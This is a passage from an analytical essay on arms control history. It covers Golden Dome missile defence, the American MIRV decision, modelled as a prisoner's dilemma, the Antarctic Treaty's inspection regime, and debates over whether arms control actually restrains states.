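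This distinction may not hold, because a small arsenal can grow and a large power may react to a defence meant for another country. George Kistiakowsky, a former science adviser to Eisenhower, warned Johnson in 1967 that a thin system would have the same international effects as a heavy one, over a longer period. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. That fits Kistiakowsky's forecast, although a government may blame its rival for weapons it built for other reasons.

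The claim in the treaty's preamble has held up less well. Both countries added thousands of warheads after agreeing to limit defences, as one would expect from Kosygin's remarks in London. Building defences may still provoke an opponent to add weapons, but limiting defences was not enough to stop the buildup.

Golden Dome, a national missile defence that President Donald Trump announced in May 2025, returns to the more ambitious designs of the 1980s. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) reports that its space-based part does not yet exist. Interceptors in orbit keep moving, so only a few are within reach of any launch site at a given moment. A rival who adds missiles at one site could therefore force the defender to add many interceptors around the world. Launching satellites has become much cheaper since the 1980s, but *Golden Dome costs driven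 by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) reports that analysts expect the number of interceptors to determine the cost.

The Pentagon puts the price of the missile shield at $185 billion and the Congressional Budget Office puts it at $1.2 trillion, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). These estimates are too far apart to say with confidence how the cost of the defence would compare with the cost of defeating it.

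The programme's stated purpose has become easier to justify. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a system meant to stop attacks by rogue states and strikes intended to kill the national leadership. Both aims are consistent with McNamara's argument, since neither requires stopping everything Russia or China could launch.

Russia and China had already condemned the plan as destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. They may still believe they can overcome the system. Soviet officials objected to SDI in similar terms while their scientists were recommending cheap countermeasures.

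As with Safeguard, the immediate obstacle is money. In August 2026 the general in charge of Golden Dome warned that it would not exist unless Congress made funding a priority (Novelly, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut deeply into a $17 billion request. The programme's deputy director said work was continuing with money already committed from the previous year (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

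According to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, the committee complained that the administration had put Golden Dome's success at risk by relying on reconciliation, a special budget procedure, to pay for it. The cut therefore does not mean that senators have come round to McNamara's view.

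## An advantage pursued and then matched: missiles with several warheads

The talks that produced the ABM Treaty in 1972 left out another new weapon, multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to attack several targets. The United States was several years ahead in developing them, and President Nixon and Henry Kissinger kept that lead instead of bargaining it away. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974, on larger missiles. By then Kissinger was seeking limits like those he had earlier helped to prevent.

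### How several warheads reward a first strike

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. Engineers then designed missiles that dropped a cluster of warheads on a single target. A MIRVed missile carries its warheads on a "bus", which releases them one after another towards widely separated targets.

Suppose two sides each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. The table shows what happens if one side attacks the other's silos with as many missiles as it can usefully fire.

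| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Attacker has left | Defender has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on each side | 100 | 50 | Nothing | 50 missiles, 50 warheads |
| Ten on each side | 20 | 100 | 80 missiles, 800 warheads | Nothing |
| Attacker ten, defender one | 20 | 100 | 80 missiles, 800 warheads | Nothing |
| Attacker one, defender ten | 100 | 50 | Nothing | 50 missiles, 500 warheads |

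If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up two missiles for every one it destroys, so it disarms itself faster than its victim. If each carries ten, one missile destroys five. Both sides then have a reason to fire first in a crisis, if only because each fears that the other is about to.

If only one side has MIRVs, it can destroy the other's silos without facing the same danger. In this narrow sense, each side is better off being the only one with MIRVs than if neither has them. If both have them, both are worse off than if neither did, because each could lose all its missiles to a fifth of the other's, so the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

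The example assumes accurate and reliable warheads, and a defender that does not launch its missiles when it sees the attack coming. It also leaves out submarines at sea, which would survive and could retaliate. MIRVs therefore threatened one part of each superpower's arsenal, its land-based missiles, though these were the largest part of the Soviet arsenal.

### Why Washington wanted the lead

President Johnson authorised the American programme in 1965, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American records. The first flight test was on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 the United States had tested MIRVs on its Minuteman land-based missile seven times and planned 21 more flights over the next year.

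John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, defended the programme at hearings summarised in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969). A single Soviet interceptor with a large nuclear warhead might destroy a whole cluster of incoming warheads, so the United States needed to spread them out. Foster called American MIRVs stabilising because they preserved the ability to retaliate. He thought MIRVs on the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile, would be destabilising because they could destroy American silos. This distinction depended on American warheads being too small or inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, but other Pentagon statements suggested that the United States was trying to make its submarine missiles accurate enough to hit hardened targets.

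General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted MIRVs for more than getting past defences. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* (1969), he argued that the United States needed them to cover a growing list of Soviet targets and to counter some 300 missile launchers the Soviet Union was still building.

Nixon missed the superiority the United States had once held. He recalled its ten-to-one advantage during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Kieninger thinks he hoped better technology would make up for the lost lead in numbers. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record that he said in June 1969 that a first-strike capability against enemy weapons "can be an asset", apparently meaning in diplomacy.

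Kissinger saw MIRVs as a crucial counterweight to the 200 to 300 land-based and submarine missiles that the Soviet Union was adding each year. Arms control analyst Michael Krepon's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) describes the Pentagon as passionate about MIRVs but lukewarm about missile defence. That difference helps explain why the administration accepted strict limits on missile defence but not on MIRVs.

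### The case for stopping the tests

Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation to the talks, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing their missile forces and defences and ending tests of new missiles and warheads. Smith argued that MIRVs would be largely unnecessary if the Soviet Union stopped building missile defences. The freeze would also end the Soviet missile build-up.

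Smith's agency expected the Soviet Union to be able to put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978. A force of 400 would then carry 3,200 warheads, about three for every American land-based missile. In the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, Smith cited an estimate that 79 per cent of the American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under his freeze, and put the figure at 44 per cent without an agreement. One official thought the survival rate could fall further, while another thought the planned American missile defence could keep it up.

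The proposal was urgent because each side could watch the other's flight tests but could not see how many warheads were inside a deployed missile. Once one side had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them, the other would have to assume it was deploying them. The House subcommittee called this the "point of no return". In October 1969 the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either country had reached that point, and urged the administration to give a freeze high priority in the talks.

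Smith briefly had some support at the Pentagon. In June 1969 Laird told Kissinger, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President's Assistant*, that a moratorium on MIRV testing during negotiations "could be useful". Kieninger says Laird accepted that a ban was in the American interest, but in the memorandum Laird only wanted to keep the possibility of a ban open and saw no need to decide yet whether he preferred one. By the autumn he opposed a ban, arguing that the United States could not reliably monitor Soviet missile defences.

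### The offers of 1970

Nixon did not let Smith propose a ban when exploratory talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and the Soviet delegation did not raise the subject either. The two governments exchanged proposals the following April, in Vienna:

| | Testing | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

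Each government proposed limits that would have constrained the other more than itself. The American proposal would have stopped Soviet engineers from testing a MIRV, but the United States had almost finished its own tests and could still have manufactured and stored MIRVs. The Soviet proposal would have stopped the United States from deploying its MIRVs while Soviet engineers caught up.

Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and be refused in Moscow. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, came to the same conclusion in his memoirs, which Krepon quotes. Dobrynin also recalled Kissinger joking that it was smart of the Soviets to suggest banning something only the Americans had. Krepon adds that, besides missile inspections, the American conditions included inspecting Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and dismantling some early-warning radars. Kissinger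 wrote that the offer would let the administration be seen to have favoured comprehensive limits.

The administration publicly defended itself by saying that it had tried to limit the activities that were easiest to verify. But *Special SALT BriefNotes* describes deployment as one of the most verifiable activities when explaining the American proposal, and as essentially unverifiable when criticising the Soviet one.

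On 24 December, Kissinger (1970) answered another appeal for a ban, from John McCloy, who chaired a committee that advised the president on arms control. The committee pointed out that the United States had never offered a ban on flight tests that did not require on-site inspection, so the Soviet Union had never refused one. It proposed a temporary standstill in which the United States would pause its deployment and the Soviet Union would stop testing. The committee wanted to protect the Minuteman force and thought the money for new strategic weapons would be better spent on conventional forces. It also doubted that the United States needed MIRVs if Soviet missile defences stayed small.

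Kissinger replied that the Soviet delegation had been "extremely coy" and that its proposals seemed no more than a formality. He added that the Soviet Union might already have started deploying MIRVs, though Soviet deployment was more than three years away.

### How the lead closed

In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads throughout the five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended it by citing the American lead in warheads, which he put at about 5,900 to 3,700.

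Soviet MIRV tests began in the summer of 1973, by Kieninger's account, and deployment in 1974. The Soviet Union then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. At that rate, it would have needed more than four years to close the gap in Haig's figures even if the United States had added no more warheads, so Kissinger's forecast about numbers was reasonable.

The total number of warheads was a poor measure of the danger, however, because the United States could still have been ahead in that total when its missile silos became vulnerable. Soviet missiles had greater throw weight (payload capacity), so they could carry more or larger warheads. According to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official Pentagon history, a couple of hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could have destroyed the Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

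By the spring of 1973, Kissinger had warned Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that unlimited MIRVs would greatly strengthen the Soviet position and could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. In May he asked Leonid Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States would have kept those it had already deployed. Brezhnev rejected the proposal, which Kissinger privately called "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

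The two governments then negotiated over numbers. Kissinger recalled in *The Detente Dilemma*, a 1983 magazine article, that in March 1974 Brezhnev offered to let the United States have 1,100 MIRVed missiles to the Soviet Union's 1,000. Washington thought the margin too small. Kieninger, however, reports that Brezhnev insisted on equal limits. In November Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 each, but they did not complete a treaty. The Soviet Union later exceeded the 1,000 missiles that Washington had found unacceptable.

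In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs. William Hyland, who had served on his staff, said the decision was truly fateful and had damaged American security.

### Who foresaw it

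Kissinger had received several warnings about MIRVs, although his regret suggests an oversight. In January 1968 McNamara had written that accurate MIRVs on the SS-9 could destroy Minuteman missiles in their silos. The House subcommittee heard from both supporters and opponents of MIRVs that the Soviet Union would have the advantage once both sides had them, because its missiles were larger. At the National Security Council meeting in June 1969, Smith said that in ten years both countries would be worse off. Krepon reports that Kissinger himself sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 about the danger to American silos once the Soviet Union also had MIRVs.

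The officials who took these warnings most seriously could not decide the policy. Smith needed Nixon's permission to propose a ban, and McCloy's committee could only advise. Kieninger thinks President Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, were willing to accept a ban in 1968 but did not say so while preparing for talks because they feared provoking the military. Raymond Garthoff, who worked on the American position, believed they would have proposed one if the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia had not prevented the talks. That claim is hard to test, since Johnson had started the programme and let the first flight go ahead.

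Nixon and Kissinger could have sought a ban on missiles with several warheads, but they gave more weight to the lead the United States would have until the Soviet Union caught up. They did not need to believe that the lead would be permanent.

### A temporary advantage and a lasting one

A temporary advantage can be worth pursuing even if everyone expects the rival to match it. Suppose the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in the first section are yearly values, so that joint restraint is worth 3 a year, sole possession 4 and joint possession 1. A four-year lead, roughly what the United States had in deployed MIRVs, would bring a total of 16, followed by 1 a year once the rival caught up. After five years the leader would have 17, compared with 15 under restraint. The totals would be equal at 18 after six years, and after ten the leader would have 22, against 30 under restraint. Two officials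 could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the policy if one looked five years ahead and the other ten.

The way a lead ends also affects how secure the two sides are afterwards. A cheap countermeasure to a missile defence leaves them roughly where they started, apart from the money spent. By contrast, the Soviet Union ended the American lead in MIRVs by copying the weapon, which left both countries' silos more exposed than before.

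There is a good case that the United States was right to take the lead anyway. MIRVs added warheads while the Soviet Union was building missiles and the United States was not. They were also insurance against Soviet missile defences, which no treaty limited until 1972. Kissinger argued in 1983 that later Soviet gains resulted partly from the failure to reach an agreement in 1974 and partly from his successors' decisions. He blamed the failure on Watergate and divisions within the American government.

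It is less clear what the lead achieved. It did not persuade Brezhnev to accept a lasting Soviet disadvantage. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, Kissinger asked in Moscow in 1974 what strategic superiority was and what anyone could do with it "at these levels of numbers". His question applies to the American lead of 1970 as well as to the Soviet gains that worried his critics.

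The comparison with joint restraint also assumes that a ban was available. If the Soviet Union would have built MIRVs whatever the United States did, holding back would only have given up the lead. Wheeler thought the Soviets might cheat, recalling that they had ended an informal moratorium on nuclear tests without warning in 1961 and carried out 113 tests within the next year. Smith saw that episode differently. He had told colleagues in June 1969, some weeks before Wheeler wrote, that the United States had been the first to declare itself free to resume testing.

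A ban would have been difficult to police and to define. The House subcommittee heard that Soviet engineers might release only one warhead in a test, launch from deep inside the country or hide the warheads in clouds of radar-reflecting chaff. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) records that experts could not find a definition that would prohibit MIRV tests but still allow spy satellites, since both could involve manoeuvring or releasing several objects in space.

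These doubts were more than a pretext for keeping an American lead. In September 1973, when Washington wanted to restrain Soviet MIRVs, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt thought none of the five partial limits officials had drafted could be verified and rejected them all, according to a record in the National Security Archive.

Verification was a weaker objection in 1969, when neither side had finished testing. The intelligence agencies judged that Smith's freeze would be the easiest option to monitor, because almost any new test or deployment would be suspicious. The Joint Chiefs' representative dissented. McCloy's committee concluded in 1970 that on-site inspection, the condition Moscow was sure to reject, would add little to American confidence in a MIRV ban. The United States never offered a test ban without on-site inspection, so it is unknown whether Soviet leaders would have accepted one.

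## A territory worth keeping from the rival: Antarctica

In the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in Washington on 1 December 1959, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to let each other inspect all their Antarctic stations at any time. About ten years later, they failed to agree on inspecting each other's missiles. Neither government had a military base in Antarctica. American officials saw little use for the continent, but they worried about what the Soviet Union might eventually do with it. Antarctica had denial value for them, meaning it was worth keeping out of a rival's hands.

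### Seven claims and two outsiders

By the 1950s Britain, France, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile had each claimed part of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 British and Argentine parties clashed at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised nobody else's, but both insisted they had rights there. American explorers had been active across the continent, while the Soviet Union relied on a Russian voyage of 1819–21, which American officials considered a weak basis for a claim.

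*The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*, by Dobransky, traces American policy through National Security Council papers. NSC 5424/1, which President Eisenhower approved in July 1954, found that Antarctica had "little or no present economic value and only remote strategic significance", but that new knowledge or technology could make it much more important. The United States would therefore reserve its rights, support expeditions and seek an agreement with the friendly claimants. The Council's planning staff had wanted to announce an American claim soon, but Eisenhower thought this would create more problems than it solved.

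In 1955 the Soviet Union announced an Antarctic expedition as part of the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a worldwide programme of research on the earth and its atmosphere that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, warned that the Soviets would never leave once they arrived, and urged the United States to claim territory there first. The planning staff also thought a claim would be the better way to counter Soviet activity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred to wait, partly because a wide claim could start disputes over areas of little or no value. Eisenhower agreed to wait. In January 1956, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1956), he wanted to reserve American rights, carry out the scientific programme and explore joint rule with friendly countries.

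The Soviet expedition set up its stations in the sector that Australia claimed. The Australian ambassador had already told American officials that his country could not risk having a place within aircraft range in hostile hands. Australia pressed Washington to make a claim. In May 1957, Boggs circulated a new draft policy in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (Boggs, 1957). The draft repeated the low estimate of Antarctica's economic value, yet its first objective was a settlement that would keep the continent under friendly control and "exclude our most probable enemies". Under this plan, the United States would announce its claim around 1 January 1959, after the IGY. The American claim and the seven existing ones could together cover the whole continent. The draft acknowledged that this would not necessarily make the Soviets withdraw and might provoke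 them to make their own claim.

Eisenhower and his advisers adopted a version of this policy in June. The minutes of the National Security Council (1957) show that they wanted to do little with the territory. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, saw no need to spend more on science there, because the United States already had a good enough basis for its claims. Eisenhower doubted that the United States would need permanent stations once the IGY was over.

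### The debate of 1958

By January 1958 officials were considering an international regime for Antarctica as an alternative to dividing it up. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) lists the questions they faced, including whether they could control the Soviet Union better inside a regime or outside it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, wanted the United States to make territorial claims early. He worried that it was spending heavily on stations in other countries' sectors and might be "building a house on someone else's lot".

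In February, American intelligence agencies addressed the question in the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958). The Soviet Union had five stations in Antarctica and was setting up a sixth. The agencies had no evidence of current Soviet military interest beyond the potential military value of scientific data, and they thought missile tests or bases for submarines and aircraft unlikely. They saw prestige and research as major motives, since Antarctic observations might improve long-range weather forecasts for Soviet farming and Arctic shipping. They expected the Soviet Union to insist on equal status and to ignore any regime that excluded it.

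Excluding the Soviet Union would therefore give the United States no control over Soviet actions. The agencies thought Moscow would probably attend a conference if Washington made no territorial claim beforehand and proposed to keep the continent free of military activity. This American estimate could have missed what Soviet leaders privately wanted, but its forecast about the conference proved correct.

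Exempting defensive weapons from the ban, as insurance against a Soviet base, could have encouraged the Soviets to build one. The State Department's intelligence director also warned that if the United States sought such an exemption, Moscow would suspect a plan to bring in military forces and might add military elements to its own stations.

On 6 March, the National Security Council debated the new policy, NSC 5804, which proposed a regime that included the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff dissented, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1958). They wanted to exclude the Soviet Union and to claim, as soon as possible, both the unclaimed sector and areas inside other countries' claims where the United States had rights. They had opposed making a claim in 1955, when the Soviet Union had no stations on the continent.

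Dulles said that he had at first shared the Chiefs' view. He had changed his mind because most of the other countries would not support excluding the Soviets and only force could remove them. He said that demilitarising the continent would meet legitimate American needs. He accepted that nobody was likely to use Antarctica for military purposes in the near future, but he was thinking about the next twenty years or more. He pointed out that few people had seen much advantage in Alaska when the United States bought it, and that Antarctica might also turn out to have considerable military value.

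Eisenhower said that Burke, who was speaking for the Chiefs, had not dealt with the possibility of a Soviet base. Dobransky writes that Burke had no response, but according to the minutes he replied that he doubted bases in Antarctica were practicable. This weakened his own case, because a Soviet presence would be less of a threat if nobody could run a useful base there. His other objections were to dealing with Moscow at all. He cited the unhappy history of negotiations with the Russians, and feared that they would exploit the proposal for propaganda and suggest similar arrangements elsewhere in the world.

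Donald Quarles, the acting secretary of defense, said that everyone would have liked to deny the Soviet Union any voice in running Antarctica, but that everyone agreed this was impossible. His remark complicates the idea that the United States saw no gain in having the continent to itself. Officials would have preferred Western control to a shared regime, and they gave it up because they could not get it. However, nobody at the meeting proposed an American military base, and several people wanted to prevent a Soviet one. The assurance game therefore describes the question of bases better than the question of who would govern the continent.

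### The bargain over claims and weapons

In May 1958 the United States invited eleven countries to negotiate: the Soviet Union, the seven claimants, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. In *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower (1958) said he did not want the continent to become "an object of political conflict". Diplomats held about sixty secret meetings before the formal conference opened in October 1959.

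The IGY had caused much of the alarm by bringing the Soviet Union to Antarctica, but it also made an agreement easier. Countries had set aside territorial quarrels and run their stations peacefully, so they already had a working arrangement to preserve. The Soviet delegate, Vasili Kuznetsov, spoke of "favourable conditions" for the conference. Beck, in *Fifty years on*, thinks these included the IGY, progress in the Geneva talks on nuclear weapons and Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States that September. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and relations deteriorated badly.

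The treaty froze every country's legal position on territory. While it is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim, and no country can make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Claimants could therefore sign without giving up their claims, and the superpowers could sign without recognising them.

The freeze also removed a reason to compete for land that nobody needed. In 1955 an American study had advised that a legal settlement would probably take account of how early, intensively and continuously each country had been active in a region. By that standard, even a station on useless ice was worth having because it strengthened a claim. Each new Soviet station gave the Americans a reason to build another, and vice versa. Under the treaty, a new station could still bring scientific results and prestige, but it could no longer strengthen its owner's claim to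 the land.

The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but armed forces may supply personnel and equipment for research and other peaceful work. The United States needed that exception because its navy ran much of its Antarctic programme. A separate article bans all nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste.

### Inspection as the price of denial

Any party entitled to take part in the treaty's regular meetings may send observers to any station, installation or piece of equipment in Antarctica, at any time. The *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* for the 1959 conference instructed the American delegation to refuse any treaty without an effective right of inspection. It also said the United States should not sign unless the Soviet Union and all seven claimants did.

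These conditions follow from Antarctica's denial value. Secret Soviet cheating would leave the United States with the outcome it had signed the treaty to prevent, and American officials thought a Soviet base there, once built, could be removed only by force. The Biological Weapons Convention could more easily do without inspectors because they saw no need to match a Soviet biological arsenal.

Inspection lowers the amount of trust that denial requires. In the earlier assurance game where being the only side without the capability was worth −2, a government had to be more than three-quarters sure of its rival. Suppose that inspectors would find a secret base with probability *d*, early enough for the government to respond and get 1 instead of −2. The expected payoff from being cheated rises to 3*d* − 2, and the loss from the rival's sole possession falls from 3 to 3(1 − *d*). Restraint is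 the better choice when:

*p* > 3(1 − *d*) / (3(1 − *d*) + 1)

If inspection has an even chance of discovering a base, the government has to be 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, but only 23 per cent sure if the chance of discovery is 90 per cent. Inspection should also make the rival more likely to hold back, because a base that others would soon discover offers less of an advantage.

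Violations in Antarctica would probably have been discovered, because there were few stations and each needed supplies from outside during a short summer. Eisenhower had nevertheless predicted "a very tough inspection problem", and Quarles had warned that enforcement would be expensive and that the United States would pay most of the cost.

The United States had asked for inspection, but inspection also put its own secrets at risk. Foreign observers could board American naval ships in Antarctica, where they might see code equipment and secret papers. Owen reported in *Memorandum From the Special Assistant for Antarctica, Bureau of International Organization Affairs* that ships likely to be inspected now carried only code equipment that observers could see without causing a lasting breach of security. One ship's crew had asked what to do about its other classified documents. The risk was small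 compared with that of opening a missile factory, which helps explain why both superpowers accepted inspection in Antarctica while resisting it at home.

The Soviet Union showed few signs of finding the idea hard to accept. In May 1959 an American diplomat suggested using military personnel as inspectors, and the Soviet ambassador did not appear to disagree, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959). At the conference, Soviet delegates objected to a proposal on nuclear explosions partly because it would complicate inspection.

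### How worthless was the continent?

Beck argues that Antarctica had a "negative strategic utility". He thinks governments mainly wanted to deny the rival bloc an advantage and had little interest in militarising the continent themselves. They were concerned with what might happen there in the long run. He quotes John Heap, a British official who worked on polar affairs for nearly thirty years, as saying that the parties gained little from the treaty but that what they stood to lose without it "made the exercise worthwhile". Heap was thinking of chaos over territorial claims as well as the Cold War.

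Some of the fears were far-fetched. In October 1959 *The New York Times* warned that the Soviet Union might turn the region into "a kind of Antarctic Albania" and blackmail the southern hemisphere with missiles. Beck acknowledges that military experts could have dismissed such talk, given the limited range of missiles and submarines then and the difficulty of operating in Antarctica. Still, a territory can be worth denying to a rival even when it poses no present danger. Dulles could accept that a base would be useless in 1958 and still want to rule one out for 1980, especially if the United States gave up almost nothing by doing so.

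The American position on nuclear explosions is harder to reconcile with the idea that the continent was worthless. *Particular generalisation* (Moore, 2008) reports that the United States at first opposed a ban because it hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests there. Antarctica was attractive for testing because it was empty and far from any city. Moore concludes that American policy was less enlightened than many accounts suggest, and that the anti-nuclear movement influenced the decision to include the ban.

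Countries in the southern hemisphere also directly influenced the outcome. In November 1959 the conference considered a proposal from Australia and Argentina to allow non-military nuclear explosions after notice and consultation. Phleger, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica*, records that Argentina, Chile and New Zealand would have preferred a complete ban. The Soviet Union would have too, but it could also accept a treaty that did not mention the subject. The final text banned all nuclear explosions, but allowed for any later international agreement on nuclear energy to apply in Antarctica.

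The American interest in testing is consistent with Beck's argument. The United States could have carried out explosions in Antarctica without keeping the Soviet Union out, so the site's usefulness was not a one-sided advantage. But the interest in testing does show that the United States was willing to give up some possible uses of the continent only under pressure. The United States did not renounce its territorial ambitions either. In February 1958 the State Department told its embassies that the proposed regime was not a permanent solution and that the United States still reserved the right to make claims. The freeze let it keep that option without deciding which parts of Antarctica were worth claiming.

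### Outer space and the seabed

American officials liked the idea that arms control in Antarctica would not affect wider disarmament talks. Herman Phleger, who led the delegation, later told Congress that the treaty was a precedent, including for the law of space. He also thought the United States would lose credibility if it rejected this treaty while demanding verified arms control elsewhere.

*Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) examines how far later agreements followed the Antarctic Treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed much of its language, banning military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the moon and other celestial bodies. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but not conventional ones. The United States wanted the same unrestricted inspection as in Antarctica. The Soviet Union argued that safety in space required visits to be reciprocal and approved in advance,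 and it prevailed. Advance approval makes inspection less useful for denying a rival the territory, because the host has time to hide things and can refuse the visit.

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone. This time the Soviet Union wanted to copy the Antarctic ban on all military activity, while the United States wanted to ban only nuclear weapons. American negotiators argued that a narrower ban would be easier to enforce and would still deal with the greatest threat, and their position prevailed. Each superpower supported only the parts of the Antarctic model that suited it in a given place.

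Musto doubts that the model would work in the Arctic, where Russia and the United States have territory and nuclear submarines have patrolled for decades. The Antarctic Treaty, by contrast, kept military forces out of a region that had none. Even there, it did not change ships' rights on the high seas, so nuclear-armed vessels may still pass through the Southern Ocean.

### Minerals, Chinese and Russian stations, and the treaty in 2026

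Dobransky expects resources to put the treaty under strain. He thinks Antarctica probably holds large quantities of oil, gas, coal and metals, and that the United States could make a full claim once it knows where they are. But he infers this from plans that Eisenhower's officials made in the 1950s, and the treaty's parties have since agreed, in 1991, to an environmental protocol that bans mining. The ban has no expiry date, though it will become easier to reopen in 2048. Eisenhower asked in 1956 whether extracting minerals there would cost too much, and distance and ice are still strong reasons to look for minerals elsewhere first.

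China opened its fifth Antarctic station, Qinling, in 2024, and Russian ships have surveyed the surrounding seabed for signs of oil and gas. Western analysts suspect that some stations could serve military purposes, for example by communicating with satellites. The American intelligence estimate of February 1958 had already mentioned that Antarctica might be useful for monitoring satellites, and Burke had warned that airfields there could quickly be converted to military use. Inspectors can see an antenna or a runway, but they cannot easily find out who uses the antenna's data or how a government plans to use the runway in a war.

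These developments have made it harder to regard Antarctica as useless, but by 2026 they had not led any major party to leave the treaty or build an openly military base. The case for denying the continent to rivals may even be stronger than in 1959, because a government that distrusts a Chinese or Russian station can send inspectors there under the treaty and would lose that right if the treaty collapsed.

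## Whether the belief causes restraint or only accompanies it

The United States and the Soviet Union had no military bases in Antarctica when they agreed to keep such bases out. Most of Nixon's advisers already thought biological weapons were of little use when he renounced them. A critic could therefore object that states give up only what they do not want, so agreements appear where they matter least. If so, neither case is much evidence that rivals might give up something valuable.

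This objection is mainly about treaties, and beliefs may still cause restraint. If a government gives up only what it does not want, its low opinion of a weapon may be what restrained it. But that opinion can also be an excuse, since officials who cannot get money for a weapon may decide that they never needed it. Whether the belief caused the restraint is therefore a separate question from whether an agreement added to it.

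### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray gave the objection its best-known form, the "arms control paradox". He argued that the rivalry that makes states need arms control also prevents them from agreeing to it, so they can get it only when they don't need it. In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray drew on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and on American and Soviet negotiations from 1969 onwards, and concluded that agreements reflected political relations but did not change them. Countries arm for political reasons, he wrote, but "they do not fight because they are armed". Eric Edelman, a former American diplomat, quotes the line in *Arms Control: Can Its Future Be Found in Its Past?*, a 2021 brief for the defence think tank CSBA.

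Two recent papers from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American institute critical of arms control, restate the case. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, points out that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control agreements with Britain or France. He thinks Russia and China want to overturn the order that Washington wants to preserve, so he sees no common interest that could support an agreement with them. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that American officials wrongly assumed Soviet leaders shared their reasoning about missile defence. The Soviet Union added warheads after the ABM Treaty limited American defences, and Russia agreed to cuts in the year the United States left the treaty.

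That sequence counts against the claim that limiting defences restrains offence. However, the ABM Treaty did not cover MIRVs, which drove much of the build-up, and Edelman attributes the quick agreement of 2002 to the remaining goodwill between the two countries. American officials had made sure that their research on missile defence could continue under the treaty, though Dodge writes that the treaty prohibited it.

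The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin anticipated Gray's objection in 1961. As CSBA recounts, they accepted that weapons reflect political conflicts but thought they also worsen them, by frightening the other side and rewarding whoever strikes first. Two governments that disagree about everything else can still both want to avoid an unintended war. Edelman, who is sympathetic to Gray, finds this case for arms control more compelling than the claim that it ends arms races. *When the world's at stake*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues from a broader range of cases that arms control is possible even in tense times.

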